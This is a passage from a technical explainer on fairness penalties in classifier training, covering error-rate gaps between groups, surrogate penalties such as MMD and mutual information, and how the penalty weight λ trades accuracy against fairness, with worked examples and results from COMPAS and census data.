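# The accuracy cost of penalising unequal error rates between groups

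## Error-rate gaps and the penalty weight

Classifiers sort cases into two classes, such as applicants who will or will not repay a loan. Developers train them on past cases with recorded outcomes and usually judge them by accuracy, the share of cases they get right. An accurate classifier can still make more mistakes about one group of people than about another, or mistakes of a more harmful kind. One remedy is to add a term to the training objective that grows with the difference between the groups' error rates. The developer multiplies this term by a penalty weight, λ (lambda). As λ rises, the difference usually shrinks and accuracy usually falls.

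Interest in such methods grew quickly after 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score US courts use to predict reoffending, wrongly labelled black defendants high risk almost twice as often as white ones. The survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found fewer than ten papers a year up to 2016, then 20 in 2017 and 46 in 2018.

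### Two kinds of error, counted by group

For example, a hospital might use a screening model to flag patients for a follow-up test, with "ill" as the positive label. The counts below are invented and cover two groups of 1,000 patients.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, flagged | 450 | 225 |
| Ill, missed | 50 | 75 |
| Healthy, flagged | 50 | 25 |
| Healthy, not flagged | 450 | 675 |
| **False negative rate** | 10% | 25% |
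| **False positive rate** | 10% | 3.6% |
| **Accuracy** | 90% | 90% |
| **Share flagged** | 50% | 25% |

The false negative rate is the share of actual positives that the model misses, which is 50 of the 500 ill patients in group A and 75 of the 300 in group B. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it flags, which is 50 of the 500 healthy patients in group A and 25 of the 700 in group B. The model is correct for 90% of patients in each group, so a hospital that checked only accuracy would not notice that an ill patient in group B is two and a half times as likely as one in group A to go home without the test.

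An error-rate gap is the difference between two groups in one of these rates, in percentage points. Here the false negative gap is 15 points and the false positive gap about 6.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced the two criteria that call for gaps of zero. Equalized odds requires both error rates to be the same in every group. Equal opportunity is weaker and requires only equal false negative rates or, equivalently, equal true positive rates (the share of actual positives that the model identifies). They had in mind cases where the positive label brings an advantage, such as a loan for someone who will repay it. Where a positive prediction does harm, false positives may matter more. Morgenstern and Roth (2021), in *Fairness in Prediction and Allocation*, contrast hiring, where the person most harmed is a qualified applicant whom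 the model rejects, with incarceration, where the person most harmed is an innocent person whom the model flags.

Demographic parity, an older criterion, ignores the true labels. It holds when every group receives positive predictions at the same rate, whatever the truth about its members. The screening model fails it by 25 points. That is a gap in selection, and it differs from a gap in errors because selection also depends on the base rate, the share of a group whose true label is positive (50% in group A, 30% in group B):

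share flagged = base rate × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

If the model made errors in group B at group A's rates, 10% for both false positives and false negatives, it would flag 34% of group B. The error-rate gaps would be zero, but the selection gap would still be 16 points. Even a model that made no errors would flag 50% of group A and 30% of group B. To reach demographic parity from there, the hospital would have to flag 200 healthy patients in group B, pass over 200 ill patients in group A, or do some of each. Hardt and colleagues objected to demographic parity partly because it rules out the perfect predictor whenever base rates differ, while equalized odds always permits it. They also objected that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another in equal proportions.

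### Why ordinary training leaves a gap

Training adjusts a model to minimise a loss, which measures how far its predictions fall from the recorded outcomes, averaged over everyone in the data. A developer can weight false negatives more heavily than false positives, but, as Bechavod and Ligett (2017) point out in *Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification*, the ordinary objective does not control how the errors fall across groups.

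Differences in risk between groups can open an error-rate gap even when the model is as good as it could be. Suppose the screening model gives every patient a score of 0.9 or 0.1 and flags the 0.9s. Suppose also that the scores are calibrated, meaning that among people given a score of p, a share p turn out positive. In both groups, then, nine in ten high scorers and one in ten low scorers are ill. If 500 of the 1,000 patients in group A score 0.9 but only 250 of the 1,000 in group B do, the result is the table above. Group B has more ill patients among its low scorers (75 against 50) and fewer ill patients in total (300 against 500), so the same cut-off gives false negative rates of 10% in group A and 25% in group B.

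Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that one should expect this whenever the distribution of risk differs between groups. They conclude that error-rate gaps are a poor test for discrimination, and that closing one often means treating some low-risk members of one group as high-risk and some high-risk members of another as low-risk. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, reached a similar view of the gaps using causal diagrams of how groups can differ. In one of their cases, ill patients look alike in both groups, healthy patients do too, and the model does not use group membership. The error rates then match even though the base rates differ, but the model's scores are not calibrated within each group, which is an instance of a wider conflict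 between fairness criteria.

Features can also be less informative about one group than another. In Morgenstern and Roth's college admissions example, the number of advanced science courses a student has taken is a useful sign of talent at a well-funded school that offers many of them, but close to useless at a school that offers none. A single model for both will tend to fit the larger group, because that group contributes more to the average loss. If most students come from the well-funded school, the model will mark down the others for not taking courses their school didn't offer. In an extreme toy case, Morgenstern and Roth suppose that one feature matches the label for two thirds of the population and is always the opposite of the label for the remaining third. The most accurate model that ignores group membership then follows the majority's pattern and misclassifies everyone in the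 minority.

Gaps in error rates can also come from a shortage of data. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split each group's error into noise (error no model could avoid, given the features), bias (error from using a type of model that suits the group badly) and variance (error that depends on which examples happen to be in the training set). A group with few examples tends to have more variance. They tested this on US census records, using a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict who earned over $50,000 a year. When they increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the false negative gap between men and women shrank by 40% and the error rates themselves fell, so that part of the gap closed without any loss of accuracy.

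Chen and colleagues estimated that even with unlimited records, a false negative gap of about 4 points and a false positive gap of about 8 points would remain. Among people in executive and managerial jobs, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men, possibly because the census answers predict men's salaries in those jobs better than women's. A penalty can narrow such a gap but cannot supply the missing information, and Chen and colleagues advise developers to look at data and features before accepting lower accuracy.

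### Where the penalty fits

A developer who wants a smaller gap can change the data, the training, or the decisions made afterwards. Of the 341 publications that Hort and colleagues reviewed, 123 changed the data, 212 the training and 56 the decisions, with some combining these approaches. Changing the data can mean relabelling borderline cases or giving extra weight to examples from rare combinations of group and outcome. Changing the decisions means setting a different cut-off on the trained model's score for each group. Hardt and colleagues proposed these group-specific thresholds as a way to reach equalized odds or equal opportunity without changing the training.

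The penalty is applied during training, as is the closely related constraint, which limits how large the gap may be. With either method, the developer sets the balance between accuracy and fairness before training starts. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, stress the practical drawback that changing this balance normally requires retraining, which takes little compute for a small model but may be infeasible for a very large one.

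### What the weight does

With a penalty, training minimises

prediction loss + λ × penalty

Bechavod and Ligett's ideal version uses the share of wrong predictions as the loss and adds two penalties, the false positive gap and the false negative gap, each with its own weight. Counted error rates change in jumps, which makes them hard to minimise directly, so in practice developers replace them with a smooth surrogate that training can reduce. λ is easiest to understand in the ideal version, where it sets how much extra error a smaller gap can justify. At λ = 0.1, closing ten points of gap justifies up to one extra point of error.

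At λ = 0 there is no penalty, and researchers measure lost accuracy against this ordinary model. A moderate λ favours models with a smaller gap among those that predict about equally well, and gives up a little accuracy where doing so narrows the gap a lot. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) tested this with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. As λ rose from 0 to 0.4, the equal-opportunity gap narrowed steadily to about zero, while the error measure, which weighted the two kinds of mistake differently, stayed nearly flat. Beyond 0.4 the penalty began to dominate and errors rose noticeably.

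When λ is very large, the prediction loss hardly counts, and almost any model without a gap will do, even a useless one. Hardt and colleagues note that a constant prediction satisfies equalized odds. If the screening model flagged nobody, its false negative rate would be 100% and its false positive rate zero in both groups, and its accuracy would fall from 90% to 60%. Training need not produce such a model, since better ones without a gap may exist. Bechavod and Ligett built an artificial dataset in which group membership matched the label 90% of the time and one other feature matched it 80% of the time. Without a penalty, the best model predicts from group membership alone, with 10% error and the largest gaps possible. With enough weight on the penalty, their model predicted from the other feature alone, which closed the gaps but doubled the error to 20%.

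The weights in that example were 300 and 600. In *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, the best value was about 0.4 for logistic regression and 0.9 for a support vector machine under the same fairness criterion. The size of λ depends on how the loss and the penalty are scaled, so a value that works well in one setting does not indicate the right value in another. One can instead compare the accuracy and the gap that each value produces.

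### Reading a trade-off curve

To see those results, a researcher trains the model once for each of several values of λ, measures accuracy and gap on data held back from training, and plots the pairs. The plot is a trade-off curve. Suppose the hospital tries four values and gets these invented results:

| λ | Accuracy | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 15 points |
| 0.1 | 89.5% | 6 points |
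| 0.5 | 88.0% | 7 points |
| 1 | 85.0% | 1 point |

The model at λ = 0.5 is less accurate than the one at 0.1 and has a larger gap, so there is no reason to use it. Sakata and Fukuchi give the standard definition, in which one model dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and strictly better on one. The Pareto frontier is the set of models that no other model dominates, in this case the other three. Among these, any model that is better on one measure is worse on the other.

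Perfect training would not have produced the discarded model. On the exchange-rate reading, when λ is 0.5, the discarded model's total is 12 + 0.5 × 7 = 15.5, while the total for the model from λ = 0.1 is 10.5 + 0.5 × 6 = 13.5, so training should have found a model with a total of 13.5 or lower. Real sweeps still produce such models because the surrogate only approximates the gap, training can stop short of the best answer, and a small test set makes the measured error and gap noisy. *FairPOT* (2025), which uses a λ to adjust a model's scores after training, found that some settings ranked people less accurately than the unadjusted model and also left a wider gap.

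Closing each point of the error-rate gap lowers accuracy more as the penalty weight λ increases. Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 narrows the gap by nine points and lowers accuracy by half a point. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 narrows the gap by another five points and lowers accuracy by another 4.5, so quoting either step alone would misrepresent the trade-off.

A measured trade-off curve may also fall short of the best frontier any decision rule could reach. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, prove that this best frontier depends on the population, on what each outcome is worth to the people involved and on the chosen measure of fairness, but not on the technique. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) adds that every classifier on the ideal frontier corresponds to some value of λ, so sweeping λ is a sensible way to look for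 it. A measured curve, though, comes from one type of model, one surrogate and a limited amount of data. If it shows a large loss of accuracy, the conflict between fairness and accuracy may be real, or the method may be falling short of what the data allow. With that caution, the main question is how fast the error-rate gap closes as λ rises, and how much accuracy is lost.

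## How an error-rate penalty is built and trained

Most classifiers learn by gradient descent. The training program calculates how the objective would change if each of the model's coefficients moved slightly, shifts every coefficient a small step in the direction that lowers the objective, and repeats this many times. The gradient is the list of slopes that guides each step. An error rate has no useful gradient. Suppose a screening model flags patients who score 0.5 or more, and an ill patient scores 0.43. A small change to the coefficients might raise that score to 0.44, but the model still misses the patient, so the false negative rate does not change and its slope is zero. The rate changes only when a score crosses the cut-off, and then it jumps.

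A program can work directly with the error counts by treating each decision as a yes-or-no variable, but *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* notes that this takes a lot of computation and scales badly to large datasets. Most developers instead replace the counts with a smooth surrogate function.

### From counts to average scores

Bechavod and Ligett (2017), in *Learning Fair Classifiers*, start from the false negative rate. Write ŷ = 1 when the model flags a person and ŷ = 0 when it does not. A group's false negative rate is then 1 minus the average of ŷ over its true positives. Subtracting one group's rate from the other's cancels the 1s, which leaves a difference between two averages:

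false negative gap = | average ŷ over A's true positives − average ŷ over B's true positives |

The false positive gap has the same form, with averages over true negatives. Behind each ŷ is a score h between 0 and 1, which the model turns into a decision by applying the cut-off. Bechavod and Ligett skip the cut-off and average h itself:

R_FNR = | average h over A's true positives − average h over B's true positives |

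R_FPR = | average h over A's true negatives − average h over B's true negatives |

When the ill patient's score rises from 0.43 to 0.44, the group's average now rises too, so training has a slope to follow. For logistic regression, the full objective is

minimise −ll(θ) + C₁ · R_FPR + C₂ · R_FNR + ½ · C₃ · ‖θ‖²

θ stands for the model's coefficients. The log-likelihood ll(θ) is the sum, over everyone in the data, of the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome, so −ll is the prediction loss. C₁ and C₂ are separate penalty weights for the two gaps. The last term keeps the coefficients small, which is a standard guard against overfitting and is unrelated to fairness.

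Two weights are useful because closing one error-rate gap can widen the other. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016) showed this with simulated data in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, using a different surrogate. In one dataset, one group had more errors of both kinds. Closing one gap reduced accuracy only slightly but could widen the other, and closing both reduced it a lot. In another dataset, one group had the higher false positive rate (30% against 14%) and the other had the higher false negative rate (31% against 12%). Closing either gap closed the other as well, because both came from a boundary that favoured positive predictions for one group.

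Computing the group averages exactly requires scores for everyone in the training set at every step, so later work often uses small random batches. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), where the model classifies the pixels of an image, uses almost the same average-score penalty on both error rates and recomputes it for each batch. Batches make the averages noisy, especially for a small group. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025) prove in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* that the gradient of a difference between group averages is still correct on average if every batch contains a fixed number of people from each group.

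With more than two groups, the number of weights grows. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) compares each group with a reference group and tests 40 random sets of candidate weights in its simulations.

### One training step by hand

The six patients below are invented. The model multiplies a test result by one coefficient and a symptom rating by another, adds the products, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function. At this point in training, the test coefficient is 1 and the symptom coefficient is 0.

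| Patient | Group | True label | Test | Symptoms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Ill | 2 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 2 | A | Ill | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 3 | A | Healthy | −1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 4 | B | Ill | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 5 | B | Ill | −1 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 6 | B | Healthy | −1 | 0 | 0.27 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the model misses nobody in group A and one of the two ill patients in group B, so the false negative gap is 50 percentage points. The average score of ill patients is 0.806 in A and 0.500 in B, so R_FNR is 0.306. The example uses only this penalty, with λ = 1 and a prediction loss averaged over the six patients.

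The slope of the prediction loss is the average of (score − label) × feature over all six patients, where the label is 1 for ill and 0 for healthy. It is −0.097 for the test coefficient and −0.167 for the symptom coefficient. Both slopes are negative, so ordinary training would raise both coefficients.

Only the four ill patients contribute to the slope of the penalty. Each contributes score × (1 − score) × feature, the rate at which that patient's score changes with the coefficient. For the test coefficient, the average contribution is 0.203 in group A and zero in group B, where the two patients' contributions cancel. For the symptom coefficient, it is zero in A and 0.197 in B. Subtracting B from A gives slopes of 0.203 and −0.197. Adding these to the slopes of the loss gives totals of 0.106 and −0.363. A step of size 1 against the gradient therefore lowers the test coefficient from 1 to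 0.894 and raises the symptom coefficient from 0 to 0.363.

| | Start | After an ordinary step | After a penalised step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test coefficient | 1 | 1.097 | 0.894 |
| Symptom coefficient | 0 | 0.167 | 0.363 |
| Average score, ill patients in A | 0.806 | 0.825 | 0.783 |
| Average score, ill patients in B | 0.500 | 0.531 | 0.574 |
| Difference in averages | 0.306 | 0.293 | 0.209 |
| Counted false negative gap | 50 points | 50 points | 50 points |

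The penalty made the model give less weight to the test, which misses patient 5, and more to symptoms, which both ill patients in group B have. Some of the gap closed through lower scores for ill patients in group A, because R_FNR shrinks whether the higher average falls or the lower one rises.

The counted gap has not changed, because patient 5 has only moved from 0.27 to 0.37. Two more steps with the same increase would move that patient past 0.5 and close the gap.

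### When the averages match and the error rates do not

In that example, the surrogate and the counted gap would eventually reach zero together, but the surrogate can also be zero when the counted gap is not. Suppose each group has ten ill patients. In group A all ten score 0.6, and in group B five score 0.9 and five score 0.3. Both groups average 0.6, so R_FNR is zero, yet at a cut-off of 0.5 the model misses none of the ill patients in A and half of those in B. Raising λ will not help, because the penalty is already at its minimum.

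The penalty can also be positive when the counted gap is zero. If ill patients in A all score 0.9 and those in B all score 0.6, the model classifies all of them as ill, but R_FNR is 0.3. A large λ would then make training give up accuracy to remove a gap that does not exist.

In *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) call the difference between the counted gap and its surrogate the "surrogate-fairness gap". They work with demographic parity, but the same reasoning applies to error rates if the averages cover only actual positives or only actual negatives. The surrogate is reliable when scores are close to 0 or 1. If every score is within 0.05 of one end, a group's average score can differ from the share flagged by at most 0.05, so two groups with equal averages can have a counted gap of at most ten percentage points. Both Yao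 and colleagues and Khatti and colleagues derive bounds of this kind. When many scores are near 0.4 or 0.6, these bounds are too loose to be of much use.

One remedy is to make the surrogate steeper. Yao and colleagues multiply each person's distance from the decision boundary by a constant before converting it to a number between 0 and 1, which pushes most of the values in the penalty towards 0 or 1. If the constant is too large, the curve is nearly a step again and the gradient nearly vanishes.

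Khatti and colleagues tested the effect of the surrogate's steepness on census and law-school data, requiring the ratio between two groups' selection rates to stay above a set level. Models trained with an ordinary logistic curve as the surrogate fell well short of the required ratio, while those trained with a curve 50 times as steep met it almost exactly.

Surrogates that use the raw, unbounded distance from the boundary can approximate the error rate even more poorly. Yao and colleagues found that 7.6% of people in a census dataset and 5.1% in the COMPAS data lay unusually far from the boundary of a logistic regression, nearly all on the positive side. A few such people can dominate a group's average, though each counts no more towards the error rate than anyone else.

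Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, point out another fault in these linear surrogates. Adding the same constant to everyone's raw score shifts both groups' averages equally, so the penalty doesn't change, even though the shift can move many people in one group across the cut-off and few in the other.

Lohaus and colleagues also trained classifiers of varying flexibility on 1,000 people from the census data. For the most flexible ones, tightening the limit on the linear surrogate had no effect on the counted gap. They attribute this to a flexible model's ability to satisfy the limit by giving extreme scores to a few people, which barely affects accuracy and leaves nearly every decision unchanged. Their own method, SearchFair, uses the surrogate only to adjust the classifier, and varies λ until the counted gap itself is close to zero.

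### What the other penalties compare

Zafar and colleagues compare how far each group's mistakes lie from the decision boundary. Each correctly classified person gets a value of zero, and each misclassified person gets minus their distance from the boundary. The surrogate is the covariance between this value and group membership, a measure of how far the two vary together. One version counts only false positives and another only false negatives. Zafar and colleagues use the covariance as a constraint, keeping it between −c and c for a chosen c, but it can also serve as a penalty. One person far on the wrong side of the boundary counts as much as several who are just over it. The covariance also averages over everyone in a group, so different base rates can affect it even when error rates are equal. Yao and colleagues derive a form that approximates error rates better.

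MinDiff compares the whole distribution of scores. The name comes from Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*. They built on earlier work by Beutel and colleagues, who had penalised the correlation between group membership and the model's predictions among true negatives. Prost and colleagues kept the framework and replaced the correlation with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistic that tests whether two samples come from the same distribution:

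MMD = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are scores from one group, b and b′ are scores from the other, and the kernel k measures how similar two scores are. The Gaussian kernel is k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/l²), which is 1 for identical scores and falls towards zero as they move apart. The kernel length l sets how quickly it falls. MMD is zero when scores are as similar across groups as they are within them. To target false positives, a developer computes MMD only over examples whose true label is negative, and to target false negatives, only over those whose true label is positive.

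Prost and colleagues tested both penalties on census records of about 40,000 people, using a small neural network to predict who earned over $50,000. Without a penalty, accuracy was 84.5% and the false positive gap between men and women was 12 points. They averaged 20 training runs for each value of λ. The correlation penalty could not bring the gap below two points, and at that level accuracy had fallen to about 65%. The MMD penalty brought the gap below one point and kept accuracy above 83%. Prost and colleagues suggest that the correlation penalty matches only the mean and variance of the scores. The result comes from one dataset, but it shows that the choice of penalty can matter more than the choice of λ.

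Other penalties measure dependence, meaning how much a person's prediction reveals about their group. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) uses kernels to measure whether people with similar predictions tend to belong to the same group. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In *MIFair*, Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) penalise the mutual information between group and prediction among true positives for equal opportunity, and a weighted sum of the mutual information among true positives and among true negatives for equalized odds. They argue that this avoids two limits of most earlier penalties, which compare only two groups at a time and handle only yes-or-no labels. A single mutual information term can cover combinations of race, sex and relationship status, for example.

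MIFair still has the averaging problem, because it estimates mutual information from each group's average predicted probability. For a yes-or-no label, the penalty is zero exactly when those averages match.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, set out to fix a different weakness, the sensitivity of existing penalties to scale and to small changes in the model. Their penalty uses the same three averages as MMD but takes logarithms:

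CS = log(average k(a, a′)) + log(average k(b, b′)) − 2 × log(average k(a, b))

This compares the averages as a ratio, so multiplying all the similarities by a constant has no effect. Liu and colleagues tested it on four tabular datasets and one image dataset. They report smaller gaps between groups in selection rates and true positive rates at competitive accuracy, and a steadier trade-off between accuracy and these gaps as the settings vary.

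Their theoretical argument is less convincing. They prove that, for bell-shaped distributions, the new measure is never larger than the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. But the new measure can be small even when the groups still differ, so this result does not show that reducing it closes the gap more reliably. The support for the penalty therefore comes from the experiments.

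The table below applies each penalty to the earlier example, in which ill patients in A all score 0.6 and those in B score 0.9 or 0.3. The counted false negative gap is 50 points in every case. The covariance uses distances in log-odds, the raw output that logistic regression converts to a score.

| Penalty | What it compares | Value, kernel length 0.1 | Value, kernel length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
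| Average scores | Group averages | 0 | 0 |
| Covariance | Distance of mistakes from the boundary | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| MMD | Whole distributions, as a difference | 1.50 | 0.02 |
| HSIC | Similarity in score against shared group | 0.19 | 0.003 |
| Mutual information, MIFair estimate | Group averages | 0 | 0 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | Whole distributions, as a ratio | 17.3 | 0.02 |

### Why λ has no natural scale

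The values in the table range from zero to 17.3 for the same 20 patients, so λ = 1 would have a different effect with each penalty. The effect would differ even between two kernel lengths for MMD, since the penalty is about 70 times larger at 0.1 than at 1. Prost and colleagues found that accuracy dropped once the kernel length fell much below 0.1, because a short kernel makes MMD very sensitive to any difference between the groups. They suggest setting the kernel length near the standard deviation of the scores.

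The form of the penalty also changes the effect of λ during training. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) penalises the squared difference between groups' average log-odds, so a difference of 2 gives a penalty of 4 and a difference of 0.2 gives a penalty of 0.04. The pressure towards equality weakens as the difference shrinks, so a fixed λ tends to leave some of the gap open. Bechavod and Ligett use the absolute difference, which keeps the pressure constant whatever the size of the gap, and a large enough λ can close the gap.

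The scale of the prediction loss matters just as much. The worked example averaged the loss over six patients. Summing it would have made its slopes six times larger, and with λ = 1 the test coefficient would have risen instead of falling. Restoring the original balance would take λ = 6. Bechavod and Ligett use a summed log-likelihood, but their penalties are differences between averages. With 2,639 people in the training data, a penalty weight of 1 with an averaged loss therefore corresponds to 2,639 in their formula. Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, averaged the loss and tried MinDiff weights of only 0.5 to 1.5. They found that raising the weight had almost no effect on very large networks.

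The effect of λ can depend on the share of positives in the dataset. A false negative penalty averages only over people whose true label is positive, while the prediction loss averages over everyone. Each positive person therefore counts for twice as much in the penalty's average as in the loss if 50% of people are positive, and 50 times as much if 2% are. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* gives a formula for the best possible classifier under an equal-opportunity penalty, which contains λ divided by the overall share of positives.

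Group sizes have a similar effect on covariance penalties. Khatti and colleagues show that the covariance between group and score equals the difference in average scores multiplied by N₀N₁/N², where N₀ and N₁ are the sizes of the two groups and N is their total. In the full census dataset, with 32,650 men and 16,192 women, this factor is 0.22. In a bank-marketing dataset that Yao and colleagues also used, where one age group has 39,210 people and the other 1,978, it is 0.046. The penalty therefore needs nearly five times the weight in the bank data to have the same effect for the same difference in average scores.

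*Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* also gives conditions under which training on the surrogates, with unlimited data, produces the same decisions as the counted objective. For demographic parity, one condition is that the prediction loss and the fairness surrogate are equally steep at the cut-off. If the fairness surrogate is twice as steep, the effect on people near the cut-off is the same as doubling λ. λ may also have an upper limit that depends on the data. The paper's objective subtracts the fairness term, so beyond that limit training could keep lowering the objective forever.

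Papers differ on whether a larger λ means a stronger or a weaker penalty. Khatti and colleagues multiply their penalty by 1/λ, so a smaller λ makes it stronger. Strengthening it on the law-school data did not always reduce the measured unfairness, which they attribute to the training problem becoming harder to solve. Monnier and colleagues warn that raw mutual information is not comparable across fairness criteria.

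### A first measured price

Bechavod and Ligett measured how much their penalty reduced accuracy on the COMPAS records that ProPublica had collected from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014. The data cover 5,278 people, 3,175 black and 2,103 white, and have well-known faults, including in the labels. The task was to use age category, gender, race, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a misdemeanour or a felony to predict who would reoffend within two years. Bechavod and Ligett trained logistic regression with a cut-off of 0.5 on a random half of the data, tested it on the other half, and averaged the test results over five such splits.

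The gaps below are the rate for black defendants minus the rate for white defendants, in percentage points. The last two rows are results that Zafar and colleagues had published for their own covariance constraint and for Hardt and colleagues' group-specific thresholds.

| Method | Accuracy | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised model | 66.5% | 18.7 | −32.6 |
| Penalty on false positives only | 64.6% | 0.06 | −0.84 |
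| Penalty on false negatives only | 65.0% | −1.0 | −0.08 |
| Penalty on both | 64.6% | 0.06 | −0.84 |
| Covariance constraint on both | 66.1% | 3 | −11 |
| Group-specific thresholds, both | 64.5% | −1 | −1 |

The unpenalised model wrongly flagged black defendants more often and wrongly cleared white defendants more often. These gaps in error rates have opposite signs, as in Zafar and colleagues' first simulated dataset, and a penalty on either one nearly closed both. With both penalties, both gaps fell below one percentage point and accuracy fell by 1.9 points, or about 50 more wrong predictions among the 2,639 people in a test half.

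That loss is modest, but the unpenalised model is only 13.5 points more accurate than predicting that nobody would reoffend, which is right for 53% of the people. The penalty removes about a seventh of that improvement.

Using the surrogate to match average scores also closed the gaps in counted error rates here, although the surrogate's bounds are loose on such data. A model that is right only two thirds of the time should give many people scores far from 0 and 1, where average scores and counted rates can diverge. Logistic regression with five features has limited ability to satisfy a penalty by giving a few people extreme scores, so a more flexible model might not do as well.

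The results in the table are not enough to rank the methods. Bechavod and Ligett copied the last two rows from Zafar and colleagues' paper instead of running those methods on their own splits. With 2,639 people, the sampling error in accuracy is close to a percentage point, much larger than the difference between 64.5% and 64.6%. Each method could also have traded accuracy against fairness differently with other settings. Bechavod and Ligett say they chose weights to reduce unfairness very aggressively, and that each result is "only one point on the achievable trade-off frontier".

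## What theory says closing a gap must cost

Bechavod and Ligett's COMPAS result is a single data point from one method. Theorists calculate how much accuracy any method must give up to narrow the gap, assuming that the developer knows the whole population and can find the best model exactly.

### Why a larger weight cannot widen the gap

Write L for a model's prediction loss and P for its penalty, so that training minimises L + λP. Take two weights, λ₁ and a larger one, λ₂. The best model under λ₁ has loss L₁ and penalty P₁, and the best model under λ₂ has loss L₂ and penalty P₂. Each model is at least as good as the other under its own weight, so

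L₁ + λ₁P₁ ≤ L₂ + λ₁P₂

L₂ + λ₂P₂ ≤ L₁ + λ₂P₁

Adding these inequalities cancels the losses and leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)(P₂ − P₁) ≤ 0. Since λ₂ > λ₁, P₂ cannot exceed P₁. The top inequality then gives L₁ − L₂ ≤ λ₁(P₂ − P₁) ≤ 0, so L₂ cannot be below L₁. For any type of model, then, a larger λ never raises the penalty or lowers the loss.

Real sweeps of the penalty weight can break this rule, partly because P and L are usually surrogates for the error-rate gap and the error rate. The proof shows that the difference in average scores can't grow, but the gap in error rates, which is measured by counting errors, still can. Accuracy can also rise while the smooth loss gets worse.

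The proof also assumes exact minimisers, and training a neural network can end in a local minimum, where no small change to the model lowers the objective but a very different model would. The inequalities hold only on the data used to compute the objective, so on held-out data either quantity can change in the opposite direction.

Finally, only λ may change between runs. In *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) chose a new regularisation strength for each λ, which is sensible practice but means that their models' objectives differ in more than λ. With two penalties, L includes everything except the penalty whose weight rises. Raising the weight on the false positive gap therefore cannot widen that gap, but it can widen the false negative gap.

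As the penalty weight λ grows without limit, the loss approaches the lowest loss of any model whose penalty is zero. That loss depends on the penalty. Berk and colleagues found that their models ended up predicting the same value for everyone, which makes all their penalties zero. Their strictest penalty squares the difference in score for every pair of similarly labelled people from different groups, and hardly any useful model can bring that to zero. A penalty on error-rate gaps compares only group totals, so more models can bring it to zero.

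### λ as the slope of the frontier

If each model is plotted with its error-rate gap on the horizontal axis and its error on the vertical axis, models with the same total of error + λ × gap lie on a straight line that falls by λ points of error for each point of gap. Minimising the total means finding the lowest such line that still touches an achievable point. Where the frontier of achievable points is smooth, its slope there equals the line's, so λ is an exchange rate: closing the gap slightly further would raise error by λ points per point of gap.

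A straight line cannot touch the bottom of a dent. Suppose only three models are available:

| Model | Error | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10% | 20 points |
| Y | 16% | 10 points |
| Z | 20% | 0 points |

X, Y and Z are all on the Pareto frontier, but Y beats X only if λ is above 0.6 and beats Z only if λ is below 0.4, so no value of λ selects Y. A sweep over λ would jump from X to Z at λ = 0.5, and the developer might conclude that there is no option between them. A constraint that limits the gap to 10 points would find Y.

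Randomising removes the dent. If the developer applies X to a random half of people and Z to the rest, the error is 15% and the gap is at most 10 points, which is better than Y. More generally, Menon and Williamson (2017) prove in *The cost of fairness in classification* that if classifiers may randomise, the frontier is convex (it has no dents) for the selection gap and for the gap in true positive rates. They caution that the proof does not extend to the ratio of selection rates. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* shows that each frontier point can be reached with some λ without random decisions, but it assumes that risk varies continuously within each group and that the model may use group membership.

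### A population whose frontier we can calculate

Suppose a test gives every patient a score. Healthy patients' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ill patients' scores follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. This is true in each of two equally large groups, A and B. The groups differ only in their base rates, with half of group A ill and a fifth of group B.

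With a cut-off of c, the false negative rate is Φ(c − 2) and the false positive rate is Φ(−c), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Ill patients in group A make up 25% of everyone, and so on for the other three categories, so

error = 0.25 FNR_A + 0.25 FPR_A + 0.10 FNR_B + 0.40 FPR_B

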